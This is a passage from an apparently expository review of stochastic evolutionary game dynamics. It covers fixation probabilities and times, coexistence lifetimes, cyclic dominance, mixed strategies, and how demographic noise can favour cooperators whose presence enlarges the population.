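Every two-strategy game with a stable coexistence point has a quasi-stationary distribution. Chalub and Souza (2026) point out in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* that this distribution is not always relevant, because a population may reach an absorbing state long before it settles into the distribution, as often happens in the neutral case.

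Chalub and Souza therefore look for signs of coexistence in the fixation probability. If populations stay near $x^*$ long enough for their starting mixture to stop mattering, a strategy's chance of takeover should be almost the same across a wide range of starting shares, forming a plateau when plotted against the starting share. They call the coexistence point "essentially metastable" if the height of this plateau stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the population grows. They prove that, among two-player snowdrift games, this happens only when $x^*$ is exactly one half.

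Chalub and Souza's condition is equivalent to equal barriers. In the example with 100 individuals, the cooperators' chance of takeover does have a plateau, varying only from about 5 to 6.4 in a billion between 10 and 50 initial cooperators. But this plateau is practically at zero and keeps falling as $N$ grows. Unless the barriers are equal, one outcome dominates, and the slightest change in payoffs makes equal barriers unequal. To keep the plateau for other values of $x^*$, Chalub and Souza have to let more than two players interact at once. Three are enough if $x^*$ lies between one third and two thirds, but the number needed grows without bound as $x^*$ approaches 0 or 1.

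This result concerns which strategy wins, not how long the mixture lasts. Chalub and Souza also suggest, from numerical results on how fast populations settle, that the conditions for exponentially long persistence seem to be missing unless $x^*=\tfrac12$. That is hard to reconcile with the exact lifetimes above, where $x^*$ is 0.3, the population settles within tens of generations, and the mean lifetime at $N=500$ is 22 billion.

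Part of the disagreement may come from their assumption that selection weakens as the population size $N$ grows, in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $w=1/\sqrt N$ in the example, the exponent becomes $0.045\sqrt N$, which is about 1 for 500 individuals and 45 for a million. Coexistence still becomes long-lived, but only in populations far larger than a fixed $w$ would require.

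### Where the diffusion approximation fails

The previous section used the diffusion approximation, also known as the Fokker–Planck approximation, which treats $x$ as a continuous quantity with a mean change and a variance. It describes ordinary fluctuations very well, but can be badly inaccurate for the rare fluctuations that end coexistence.

The trouble is in the exponent. In place of $L=\ln(T^+/T^-)$, the diffusion approximation integrates

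$$\frac{2\,(T^+-T^-)}{T^++T^-} = 2\tanh\frac L2 = L-\frac{L^3}{12}+\dots$$

Since $L$ is of order $w$, each barrier is off by an amount of order $w^3$. The exponential contains the barrier multiplied by $N$, so the error in the exponent is of order $Nw^3$. The result is reliable only if this error is small, which requires $w$ to be well below $N^{-1/3}$.

Many calculations add a second simplification and replace the integrand with a straight line through zero at $x^*$. For the Moran process, this ignores a curvature of the order of $w^2$ and lowers the upper limit on $w$ to about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 for 100 individuals and 0.01 for 10,000. Weak selection ($w$ much smaller than 1) therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate result, and a value of $w$ that works for a small population can be too high for a large one.

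The Moran game with $T=4$, $R=3$, $S=2$, $P=1$ and $w=1$, used several times above, shows how far apart the versions can be:

| | Correct barrier | Full diffusion | Straight-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooperators | 0.1409 | 0.1385 | 0.1000 |
| Loss of defectors | 0.0797 | 0.0794 | 0.1000 |

The straight-line version makes the two barriers equal, so it leaves out the exponential advantage cooperators have in this process, a factor of about 450 for 100 individuals. For 500 individuals, it also overstates the exponential part of the lifetime by a factor of about 25,000. The full diffusion approximation is much more accurate here, but its error also grows exponentially with population size.

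Mobilia and Assaf ran a similar comparison for a stag hunt with 100 individuals. At $w=0.1$, where $Nw^2=1$, the straight-line version's estimate of the chance that a small minority takes over was off by about 7%. At $w=0.75$, its errors were exponentially large.

The Fermi rule is an exception. Its $L$ is exactly a straight line, so the cruder approximation gives the right exponent even though the full diffusion approximation does not. In the example with $x^*=0.3$ and 500 individuals, the full approximation overestimates the probability that cooperators take over, relative to the probability that defectors do, by a factor of about ten. Assaf and Mobilia regard the cruder approximation's success as a coincidence. This success also explains why earlier work on the Fermi process found that diffusion formulas fitted so well.

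### Stag hunts and dominance games

In a stag hunt, selection pushes the population away from the coexistence point, so no stable mixture delays the loss of a strategy. Reversing the sign of the payoff difference in the example, to $x-0.3$, gives a stag hunt with the same $x^*$. If six of 20 individuals cooperate at the start, this population loses a strategy after 14 generations on average, compared with 23 without selection and 36 in the snowdrift version.

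The barrier now affects the probability of a takeover rather than the time. The chance that a few cooperators take over a population of size $N$ falls as $e^{-0.045N}$, apart from factors that change more slowly with $N$. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of taking over, compared with 1 in 100 without selection.

Once a takeover gets going in a stag hunt, it is quick. Antal and Scheuring found how the mean time for a lone mutant's successful takeover grows in large Moran populations:

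| Game | Steps to takeover |
|---|---|
| One strategy always ahead | $N\ln N$ |
| Stag hunt | $N\ln N$ |
| No selection | $N^2$ |
| Snowdrift | exponential in $N$ |

The time grows as $N^{3/2}$ on the borders between these games, where exactly one of the two payoff differences is zero. Dominance games and stag hunts take $N\ln N$ steps because most of those steps occur at the beginning and the end, when one type is so rare that few steps change the number of each type.

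These results are for large $N$. For small populations, Antal and Scheuring evaluated the exact formula for about 50,000 random payoff tables at each size from 2 to 100. No stag hunt took longer than the neutral $N(N-1)$ steps. Takeover was also never slower than neutral when both lone mutants started at a disadvantage, and never faster when both had a better than neutral chance of taking over. They offer these patterns as conjectures. If the second holds, tit-for-tat's takeover of a population of defectors is not only possible but fast.

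### Equal times for unequal chances

A lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators can have very different chances of taking over, but Antal and Scheuring proved that those that succeed take the same time on average. This holds for any payoffs and any population size, as long as the numbers change by one at a time and either type can increase whenever both are present.

In the donation game with ten players, $b=3$, $c=1$ and $w=1$ under the Fermi rule, a lone defector takes over 74% of the time and a lone cooperator about once in 220,000 attempts. Either takeover lasts 85 steps on average, less than half the 180 steps it takes when neither type has an advantage. When a disadvantaged type does take over, it does so through a short run of luck.

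The proof runs the film backwards. Consider any history that leads from one cooperator to $N$. It passes from $j$ to $j+1$ cooperators exactly once more than it passes back, for every $j$ along the way. Reversed, and shifted by one step at the ends, it becomes a history of the same length that leads from one defector to a population of defectors. The probabilities of the two histories differ by the factor

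$$\frac{T^+_1T^+_2\cdots T^+_{N-1}}{T^-_1T^-_2\cdots T^-_{N-1}},$$

which is the same for every history. It affects how often each kind of takeover happens and cancels out of the average time. Since it cancels for each length separately, the whole distribution of takeover times is identical, too.

### When an advantage slows a takeover

In small populations, a mutant that always has the advantage can take longer to take over than a neutral mutant, even though one would expect stronger selection to speed up its takeover.

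*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* contains the reason in a formula. Write the mutant's payoff advantage as $u\,i+v$ when there are $i$ mutants. Under the Fermi rule with small $w$, the mean time of a successful takeover by a single mutant is

$$2N(N-1)-w\,u\,\frac{N(N-1)(N^2+N-6)}{18}.$$

The constant $v$ has dropped out, so to this order the takeover time depends only on how the mutants' advantage changes as they multiply, not on its size. If the advantage shrinks, $u$ is negative and the takeover takes longer than a neutral one.

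*The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) examines this slowdown beyond weak selection, using a Moran process with exponential fitness. In its prisoner's dilemma, $T=5$, $R=1$, $P=0$ and $S=-0.1$, so defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 4 against a cooperator but only 0.1 against a defector. In a population of 20, a neutral mutant that takes over needs 380 steps on average. A lone defector that takes over needs up to 4% more time than this when the selection intensity $w$ is below about 0.07, but 81% less when selection is very strong.

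Altrock and colleagues calculated how long a successful run spends at each number of defectors. Without selection, it spends 20 steps at each. Weak selection speeds up the early spread of defection but lengthens the stay among the last few cooperators, where defectors have almost no advantage left. As selection increases from zero, this delay at first exceeds the time saved earlier, so the whole run takes longer.

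The average fixation time is also subject to a statistical selection effect, because it covers only the runs in which the mutant takes over. Altrock and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of four individuals in which the number of mutants rises or falls by one at each step with equal probability, except that a lone mutant has a bias towards multiplying. Without the bias, a lone mutant takes over a quarter of the time and needs 5 steps on average. With the strongest possible bias, it always takes over and needs 9 steps on average. The average rises because it now includes runs that fell back to a single mutant and would have ended there without the bias, and these runs are long.

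In a snowdrift game with $T=1.2$, $R=1$, $S=0.1$ and $P=0$ in a population of 30, stronger selection first slows the takeover by a lone defector, then makes it faster than under neutral drift at values around $w=5$, and finally slows it without limit. In an infinite population, these payoffs would balance at one-third cooperators, equivalent to ten individuals in a population of 30. Because individuals don't play against themselves, the actual balance in a population of 30 is at 6.7 cooperators. This is so close to zero that it takes very strong selection to keep the last cooperators from disappearing.

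For prisoner's dilemmas, the range of $w$ in which the slowdown occurs shrinks as $1/N$, so the effect is specific to small populations. Altrock and colleagues knew of no experiment that had found it, and said that until recently there had been little reason to look.

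## Games with three or more strategies

When a population with three strategies loses one, the earlier results for two strategies apply to the population that remains. We can picture the population as a point in a triangle, where each corner is a population with a single strategy and each edge is a mixture of two. If one individual changes at a time, the point must reach an edge before it can reach a corner, and it can't go back from an edge to the interior. Which strategy survives often depends on which edge the point reaches first.

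As a baseline, suppose that three types start in equal numbers and differ only in name. Individuals meet in random pairs, and when two types meet, each is equally likely to replace the other. If each individual has one encounter per unit of time on average, drift eliminates one type after about $0.58N$ units and a second after about $1.62N$.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied the same kind of population with a fixed winner for each encounter. A replaces B, B replaces C, and C replaces A. In an infinite population, the shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ follow

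$$\dot a = a(b-c), \qquad \dot b = b(c-a), \qquad \dot c = c(a-b).$$

These equations keep the product $abc$ constant, so the population circles the point of equal shares forever. The cycles are neutrally stable, which means that selection neither returns a population pushed onto a wider cycle nor moves it further out.

In a finite population, random changes move the point from one cycle to another. The product $abc$ is $1/27$ at the centre and zero on the edges, so it measures how far out the population has gone. When an A replaces a B, the product becomes $(a+\tfrac1N)(b-\tfrac1N)c$. Averaging over the three kinds of encounter, the terms that depend on who beats whom cancel and leave

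$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\overline{abc} = -\frac3N\,\overline{abc},$$

where the bar denotes an average over many populations. After $N$ units of time, the average product has fallen to 5% of its starting value. It falls at exactly the same rate when coin tosses decide the encounters, so by this measure cyclic competition gives the three types no protection.

Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that the first type is lost after a mean time of $0.62N$, only slightly longer than the $0.58N$ for coin tosses. They treated the distance from the centre as a two-dimensional random walk that ends at the edge. Their formula implies that 48% of populations have lost a type by time $N/2$, 83% by time $N$ and 99% by time $2N$. Simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals fell on a single curve once time was divided by $N$.

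The second loss follows quickly, because one of the two remaining types always beats the other. Even if the winner starts as a single individual among 1,000, it takes over in about 15 units of time on average, compared with about 620 for the first loss. The survivor is always the type that the first lost type could beat. For example, if rock disappears first, scissors survive because they beat paper.

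This explains an effect called "survival of the weakest", which Yu and Jack (2025) describe in *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance*. If the three types win their encounters at different rates, the one with the lowest rate tends to dominate. In the equations of Reichenbach and colleagues, each type's share at the coexistence point is proportional to the rate at which the other two compete. Suppose that A beats B at rate 2, C beats A at rate 1.5 and B beats C at rate 1. The shares are then 22% A, 33% B and 44% C. A is the rarest, so it is the most likely to disappear first. If it does, B, the weakest competitor, eliminates C.

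Reichenbach and colleagues compare their result with experiments by Benjamin Kerr and others on three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain produced a poison, one resisted it and one was sensitive to it. In well-mixed flasks only one strain survived. Reichenbach and colleagues note that the agreement is only qualitative. A flask holds many millions of bacteria, so a time of $0.62N$ would be millions of generations. Drift along neutral cycles is therefore very unlikely to have ended coexistence there.

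*Coevolutionary dynamics of a variant of the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2019) has individuals interact in threes instead of pairs and finds a lower probability of extinction at every time. Near the coexistence point, each type makes up a third of the population, so an interaction that needs an additional participant of a particular type happens a third as often. This reduces the variance of the noise to a third of its value in the original model. Much of the delay in extinction therefore comes from less frequent interactions.

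### Cooperators, defectors and non-participants

Cooperation games become cyclic if people can stay out of them. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes a game in which a few randomly chosen individuals may take part in a joint project. Cooperators each contribute 1, the total is multiplied by $r$, and all participants, including defectors, share the result equally. "Loners" stay out and receive a small fixed payoff $\sigma$, which is more than participants get in a group of defectors but less than they get in a group of cooperators.

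Defectors do better than cooperators when most individuals take part. When most participants are defectors, loners do better than participants. When most individuals are loners, the few participants form small groups, and cooperators begin to earn more than defectors on average, although defectors still earn more within every group.

Hauert and colleagues show how cooperators can earn more than defectors on average even though defectors earn more within each group. Their example has two groups of ten, with $r=5$. In the group with eight cooperators and two defectors, cooperators earn 3 and defectors earn 4. In the group with two cooperators and eight defectors, cooperators earn 0 and defectors earn 1. Over both groups, the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average defector 1.6, because most cooperators are in the group where everyone earns more.

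Under the replicator equation with $r>2$, the three strategies follow closed orbits around a coexistence point. A finite population that copies in the corresponding way should therefore move outward and lose its first strategy in a time proportional to $N$, as in rock-paper-scissors. What happens to cooperation then depends on which strategy disappears:

| First to disappear | Remaining two | Survivor |
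|---|---|---|
| loners | cooperators, defectors | defectors |
| cooperators | defectors, loners | loners |
| defectors | cooperators, loners | cooperators |

Losing the loners is therefore fatal to cooperation, although loners contribute nothing.

Hauert and colleagues found stable oscillations in a simulation of 5,000 players, but they used a different rule, in which a player always copies a randomly chosen individual who has earned more. The simulation ran for a million interactions, or 200 per player, so it doesn't show how long the three strategies would last.

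### When selection pulls the cycle inward

If the dynamics pull the population even slightly towards coexistence, the time until the first strategy is lost grows exponentially with population size instead of linearly. In *Anomalous finite-size effects in the Battle of the Sexes* (2007), Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey studied a game between $N$ males and $N$ females. Males are either faithful or philanderers. Females are either fast or coy, and coy females insist on a long courtship. Philanderers do well among fast females, but once philanderers are common, coy females have the advantage. Faithful males then do better, and once they are common, fast females do better because they skip the long courtship.

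The ordinary replicator equation again gives neutral cycles here. The adjusted equation for the Moran process, which differed only in pace in the two-strategy games, bends the cycles slowly inward because it divides by average fitness separately for males and females. If $r$ now stands for the distance from the point where all four strategies are equally common, the average pull is

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\tilde\omega^2 r^3, \qquad \tilde\omega = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

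At an ordinary stable point, the pull is proportional to the distance. Here it is proportional to the cube of the distance, so it almost vanishes near the centre, where drift moves the population about nearly unopposed. While all four strategies survive, the probability of finding the population at a particular point is proportional to

$$e^{-d r^4}, \qquad d = \frac{\tilde\omega^2 N}{2}.$$

This quasi-stationary distribution is nearly flat in the middle and then drops steeply. Its width shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so quadrupling the population reduces fluctuations by about 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary bell-shaped distribution.

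The first loss is nevertheless very slow in large populations because the pull is strong near the edges. With 100 individuals of each sex and $w=0.5$, fewer than 0.1% of simulated populations had lost a strategy after 100 generations. The fitted formula for the mean time grows roughly as $e^{0.12N}/\sqrt N$, so adding about 20 individuals of each sex multiplies it by about ten. Once one sex has only one strategy left, the other soon loses a strategy too. If all remaining males are philanderers, for example, coy females take over.

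### Hawks, doves and players who mix

In the hawk-dove version of the snowdrift game, two animals meet over a resource. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. Suppose the resource is worth 1 and a fight reduces the loser's payoff by 2. Two hawks then average $-\tfrac12$ each, two doves average $\tfrac12$, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 1 while the dove gets nothing. At equilibrium, animals behave as hawks half the time.

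Animals in a population may play hawk half the time on average either because half of them always play hawk and the rest always play dove, or because every animal chooses at random each time with equal probability. The usual replicator equation doesn't distinguish these cases, because it tracks only how often animals play hawk. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, therefore put three types into one population of size $N$ (their $K$): pure hawks, pure doves, and mixed players who use the equilibrium strategy.

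All three strategies earn the same payoff whenever hawks and doves are equally common, whatever the share $y$ of mixed players. The deterministic equations therefore have a line of equilibria, which runs from a population of only mixed players ($y=1$) to one of half hawks and half doves ($y=0$). Selection quickly brings the population to this line but does not move it along the line once it is there.

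Random changes keep moving the population off the line of equilibria, and selection favours mixed players as it brings the population back. Suppose the population is 40% hawks, 30% doves and 30% mixed players. Hawks earn 0.175, doves 0.225 and mixed players 0.2. The average is 0.1975, less than mixed players earn, because the more common pure type earns less than the other. Mixed players also beat the average when doves outnumber hawks. If the shares of hawks and doves differ by $\delta$, mixed players earn $\delta^2/4$ more than average.

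Random sampling makes $\delta^2$ of order $1/N$. On average, mixed players gain $y/(2N)$ per unit of time, while the variance of the random change in $y$ is $y(1-y)/N$. The strength of selection cancels out because stronger selection gives mixed players a larger advantage for a given imbalance but also makes imbalances smaller. Both terms are proportional to $1/N$, so population size changes how fast the population moves along the line but not which end it is likely to reach.

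Nunn and colleagues give the chance that mixed players take over as

$$1-\frac{1-(1+d)e^{-d}}{1-\tfrac32 e^{-1/2}},$$

where $d=(1-y)/2$ is now the share of pure doves. From equal thirds, this is 51%. They report that the formula agrees with simulations for a population size of 2,000. Solving for the takeover chance with the mean gain and variance above gives a simpler expression, $y(2-y)$, and a somewhat higher chance of 56%. In both versions the chance depends only on the starting mixture and stays below one however large the population is.

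Nunn and colleagues settle an old disagreement about whether the chance of ending with only mixed players approaches one as the population grows. They show that noise favours mixed players, but that this advantage weakens with population size as fast as the noise itself does. In one classical argument, the "trembling hand" (small random errors in play) also favours mixed players, but their chance should approach one. In 1998, Carl Bergstrom and Peter Godfrey-Smith found in simulations that mixed players were favoured but that their chance stayed below one.

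From equal thirds, the population takes about $N$ units of time to reach one end of the line. Either only mixed players then remain, or they have disappeared and hawks and doves coexist in a metastable mixture. By the barrier calculation in the previous section, the lifetime of this mixture grows roughly as $e^{N/16}$. With 2,000 animals, the population reaches an end in about 2,000 units, while the hawk-dove mixture lasts on the order of $e^{125}$ units, or more than $10^{50}$.

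A similar rule holds for any three strategies that play hawk with different probabilities. Two of them must lie on the same side of the equilibrium probability, and in a large population the first to disappear is almost certainly one of these two. The one closer to the equilibrium is more likely to outlast the other, but it can die out first. In one simulation that started with equal numbers of animals playing hawk 10%, 30% and 90% of the time, the 30% type died out even though it was closer to the equilibrium of 50% than the 10% type was.

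Nunn and colleagues also consider repeated mutation, at intervals longer than $N$ but much shorter than $e^N$, so that at most three strategies are present at once. If all strategies lie on one side of the equilibrium, the population stays within a distance of about $1/\sqrt N$ of it. If pure hawks are already established on the other side, selection towards the equilibrium is much weaker relative to drift, and the strategies of the remaining animals can move far from it even in a very large population. A lasting mixture of strategies can then arise by chance. If only pure hawks, pure doves and mixed players are possible, mixed players should dominate in the long run, because a single mixed player can invade a hawk-dove mixture with probability of order $1/N$ and the reverse invasion is far less likely.

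### Cooperation caused by microbes

A model by Lewin-Epstein and Hadany (2020), in *Host–microbiome coevolution can promote cooperation in a rock–paper–scissors dynamics*, shows that even a population of thousands may not keep its strategies for long when the cycles are wide. Each host carries one of two microbes, α or β, and α makes its host cooperate. Hosts may have a gene that resists this effect, at a fitness cost $\delta$, so only susceptible hosts with α cooperate, at a cost $c$. Microbes can pass between hosts during an encounter, so α may benefit from making its host help another that α has just infected.

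If resistance costs more than cooperation and the benefit of cooperation is large enough, cooperators take over. If resistance is cheaper, the types can chase one another in a cycle:

1. Resistant hosts displace cooperators, because they pay less and still receive help.
2. Once hosts resist, α has no effect on behaviour, and β displaces it if β spreads more easily.
3. Without α to resist, resistance is a useless expense, and susceptible hosts return.
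4. Among susceptible hosts, α can invade again.

In an infinite population, all four types can persist. At the coexistence point, a fraction $\delta/c$ of susceptible hosts carry α, which is 60% if $\delta=0.03$ and $c=0.05$. With these costs, the population spirals into this point when the benefit is six times $c$. When the benefit is ten times $c$, the population swings chaotically around the point, and one type often comes close to taking over.

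Lewin-Epstein and Hadany then simulated 10,000 hosts for up to 5,000 generations, with 200 runs for each set of parameters. Without mutation, well-mixed populations lost cooperation under many of the conditions for which the deterministic model predicts coexistence. Resistant hosts with α often took over when resistance reduced fitness almost as much as cooperation did, and susceptible hosts with β often took over when resistance reduced fitness very little. A population of 10,000 gives a type little protection from chance extinction, because the risk depends on how few individuals of that type remain at the low point of its cycle.

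The average share of cooperators in these simulations can be misleading. In well-mixed populations without mutation, an intermediate average usually meant that cooperators had taken over in some runs and died out in others, not that individual populations still contained a mixture.

Mutation and spatial structure each greatly widened the range of conditions under which cooperators and other types coexisted. At a mutation rate of $10^{-4}$ per newborn, 10,000 hosts produce about one mutant microbe and one mutant gene every generation, so a lost type soon reappears. Rates ten times higher or lower gave similar results. In the spatial version, hosts lived on a grid of 100 by 100 sites and interacted only with neighbours. A type that dominated one area was rare in others, which dampened the swings in the whole population. Without mutation, even a population on a grid must eventually lose types,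 though in the simulations it usually kept them for thousands of generations.

### From absorption to cycles

Rare mutation can also turn a series of takeovers into a cycle. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. Only always-defect is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that when everyone plays it, any player who switches alone gets a lower payoff. Yet finite populations moved from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. In the long run, they could spend almost all their time at tit-for-tat.

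In this example, a population of 50 evolves under the Fermi rule with $w=0.1$. Each pair plays ten rounds, and each round has payoffs $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. Tit-for-tat players lose 0.1 from their payoff per game for keeping track of their partner. When mutation is rare, only takeovers by single mutants matter, as described in the section on fixation probability. A single neutral mutant takes over with probability $1/50 = 0.02$.

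| Population | Successful mutant | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| always defect | tit-for-tat | 0.072 |
| tit-for-tat | always cooperate | 0.025 |
| always cooperate | always defect | 0.87 |
| always cooperate | tit-for-tat | 0.015 |

The other two takeovers almost never happen. If all mutations are equally likely, the population spends 73% of its time at tit-for-tat, 25% at always-defect and 2% at always-cooperate. Tit-for-tat is the most common because defectors cannot invade it directly and unconditional cooperators have only a tiny advantage over it. When unconditional cooperators do take over by near-neutral drift, defectors soon exploit them.

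As with two strategies, these shares depend on the mutation rates. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced equal mutation rates with other plausible patterns and found less cooperation in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with punishment. If defectors in the example above produce tit-for-tat mutants a tenth as often, perhaps because the strategy is more complex, the population spends 77% of its time defecting and 22% playing tit-for-tat.

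More frequent mutation keeps several strategies present, and noise can then cause cycles in a different way. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an infinite population would settle into a steady mixture of strategies through shrinking oscillations. In a finite population, random births and deaths keep disturbing that mixture, and the disturbances build up into regular cycles between cooperation and defection, much as irregular pushes can keep a swing moving at its natural rhythm.

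## When chance favours cooperators: populations whose size depends on cooperation

Most of the models so far keep the population size fixed, so a population of cooperators is never larger than a population of defectors. In nature, cooperation often lets more individuals live in the same space. For example, some yeast cells release the enzyme invertase, which breaks down sucrose outside the cell into simpler sugars that any nearby cell can use. Where simple sugars are scarce, a population that makes invertase can grow denser than one that doesn't.

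Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, showed that chance can favour a different type when population size depends on cooperation. A lone cooperator can be more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators, even though defectors reproduce faster in every mixture. This never happens in the donation game at a fixed population size.

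### A public good that everyone uses

In the model, producers (the cooperators) release a substance that speeds up everyone's reproduction. Non-producers (the defectors) use it but don't make it. With $n$ individuals in total and an amount $q$ of the substance, the average growth rates per individual are

$$\underbrace{b(1-c)+rq-\kappa n}_{\text{producers}}, \qquad \underbrace{b+rq-\kappa n}_{\text{non-producers}}.$$

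Here $b$ is the birth rate without the substance, $c$ is the fraction of that rate that a producer gives up, $r$ measures the benefit of the substance, and $\kappa n$ is the death rate from crowding. The substance decays over time, but using it does not consume it.

Non-producers always grow faster by $bc$, so in an infinite population they take over. The substance then disappears and the population shrinks. Let $N_C$ be the usual size of a population of producers and $N_D$ that of a population of non-producers, with $N_C>N_D$.

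If the cost is small, the population quickly grows or shrinks to the size that its current mixture can sustain, and the mixture itself changes only slowly. At zero cost, selection does not change the mixture at all. The possible resting points then form a straight line,

$$\frac{n_C}{N_C}+\frac{n_D}{N_D}=1,$$

where $n_C$ and $n_D$ are the numbers of producers and non-producers. With $N_C=200$ and $N_D=100$, an even mixture settles at about 67 of each, or 133 in total.

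### Why fluctuations return with more producers

Random births and deaths keep pushing the population off this line. As it returns, both types grow or shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same, but their numbers do not return to what they were.

The table shows four equally likely chance events in a population at an equilibrium of 100 producers and 50 non-producers. Random changes in the number of producers are about 1.4 times as large as those in the number of non-producers because there are twice as many producers.

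| Chance event | Producers after the return | Producers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more non-producers | 90.9 | 62.5% |
| 10 fewer non-producers | 111.1 | 71.4% |
| 14 more producers | 106.5 | 69.5% |
| 14 fewer producers | 92.5 | 63.2% |
| Average | 100.3 | 66.7% |

On average, the number of producers has risen slightly and the number of non-producers has fallen slightly, to 49.9. Constable and colleagues describe this bias as a selective pressure in favour of producers. But the producers' average share is still two thirds. Their average number rises because the population is larger when their share is high.

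### A mutant's chance depends on the number of residents

At zero cost, a type's chance of taking over therefore equals its current share of the population, as in the neutral Moran process. A lone producer among non-producers is one of about 100 individuals, and a lone non-producer among producers is one of about 200. Their chances of taking over are

$$\rho_C=\frac1{N_D}=\frac1{100}, \qquad \rho_D=\frac1{N_C}=\frac1{200}.$$

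The producer is twice as likely to succeed, simply because it has half as many residents to displace.

With a cost, selection works against this advantage. The formulas that Constable and colleagues derive for a small cost give, to a good approximation,

$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_D}\approx\frac{N_C}{N_D}\,e^{-cN_D}.$$

Producers keep the advantage as long as this ratio is above 1, which means

$$c<\frac{\ln(N_C/N_D)}{N_D}.$$

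For populations of 200 and 100, the largest cost is about 0.7% of the baseline birth rate:

| Cost | Lone producer takes over | Lone non-producer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

In populations ten times as large, the limit falls to 0.07%. The factor $N_C/N_D$ is still 2, but drift is weaker relative to selection. A larger benefit from cooperation raises the limit only slowly, because the limit depends on the benefit's logarithm. If non-producers still number 100, doubling the limit to 1.4% takes 400 producers instead of 200, and doubling it again takes 1,600.

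### Many small patches

A large population can avoid this limit if it consists of many small patches. Constable and colleagues assume migration is so rare that a migrant's descendants either take over the new patch or die out before the next migrant arrives. Each patch then normally contains only one type, and patches compete by sending out migrants.

A patch of producers has two advantages. Its migrants face fewer residents, as before, and it sends out more migrants because it contains more individuals. At zero cost, 200 producers each have a small chance $m$ of migrating and then a 1/100 chance of taking over, so the patch converts other patches at a rate of $2m$. A patch of 100 non-producers does so at a rate of $100m\times\tfrac1{200}=m/2$. The producers' advantage is therefore fourfold instead of twofold.

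Population size therefore counts twice, and the largest cost doubles:

$$c<\frac{2\ln(N_C/N_D)}{N_D}.$$

With 200 and 100 individuals per patch, this limit is 1.4%. At a cost of 1%, a lone non-producer is more likely to take over a patch of producers than the reverse, but a patch of producers still converts others about 1.5 times as fast. With very many patches, a lone producer has about a 0.2% chance of taking over all of them, while a lone non-producer has practically none. The limit depends on the number of individuals in a patch, not the number of patches, so the whole population can be any size.

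The derivation also assumes that the public good stays in the patch where it was made. In simulations, the reversal weakened and eventually disappeared as individuals or the public good moved more freely. With enough movement, the patches behave like one large well-mixed population, which is the worst case for producers.

Producers can also benefit when patches contain both types. In one simulation with 10,000 patches and a cost of 2%, each patch began with one producer and one non-producer. Producers increased overall, although nearly all patches were mixed most of the time. The same equations without noise predicted that non-producers would take over.

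### Is a yeast population small enough?

Constable and colleagues conclude that a well-mixed yeast culture is far too large for the reversal. In a culture that supports a million non-producers or two million producers, the largest cost that would still allow the reversal is about 0.00007%, while the measured cost of making invertase is around 6%. They expect non-producers to dominate such a culture.

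They consider the reversal plausible for yeast living in patches. In their example, patches are 67 micrometres across and hold either 28 non-producers or 302 producers. With these numbers, the formulas allow a cost of up to 8.5% in a single patch and 17% with many patches, both above the measured 6%. They also cite an earlier experiment on agar plates, in which non-producers started at 1% of the yeast and became undetectable after about 800 generations.

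This support is weaker than it seems, because Constable and colleagues chose the patch size and the crowding rate to illustrate the effect. They also applied the cost only to the baseline birth rate, which is about a tenth of the total birth rate in a population of producers. If a producer instead gives up a fraction of its whole birth rate, the same method gives a limit of about 3% for a single patch and 6% for many patches, which is roughly the measured cost. The agar experiment does not resolve the question, because producers on a surface also benefit from having other producers as neighbours.

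### Is it the noise or the numbers?

This reversal requires both noise and a link between cooperation and population size. Without noise, non-producers take over whenever production has a positive cost. If population size did not depend on cooperation, $N_C$ and $N_D$ would be equal. A lone producer and a lone non-producer would then have the same chance of taking over at zero cost, and any positive cost would make the producer's chance lower.

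The advantage of producers comes from the link between production and population size. Noise allows a disadvantaged type to win, but it doesn't favour producers from a given starting mixture. Constable and colleagues note that if a population starts with equal numbers of both types, their chances are equal when production has no cost, and non-producers have the better chance at any positive cost, however much producers enlarge the population. Producers can have the better chance only when each type is introduced as a single mutant into a settled population of the other.

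An earlier model gave the same result a different explanation. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, let altruists raise the number of individuals that a habitat can hold from $N_i$ to $N_f$. A simple estimate of the two takeover chances gives the condition

$$s<\frac1{N_i}-\frac1{N_f},$$

where $s$ is the altruists' fitness disadvantage. For 100 and 200 individuals the limit is 0.5%, and for 90 and 100 it is 0.11%. Their numerical solutions, mostly for populations of around 100, agreed closely with a refined version of this condition.

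The lone non-producer is worse off mainly because it starts with a smaller share of the population. Without selection, the chance of takeover equals the starting share. This also holds in the model of Houchmandzadeh and Vallade, although they attribute the altruists' success to the greater random noise that selfish mutants face. In the public-good model, random changes in the producers' share are no slower in a larger population, because crowding makes its members die and be replaced faster.

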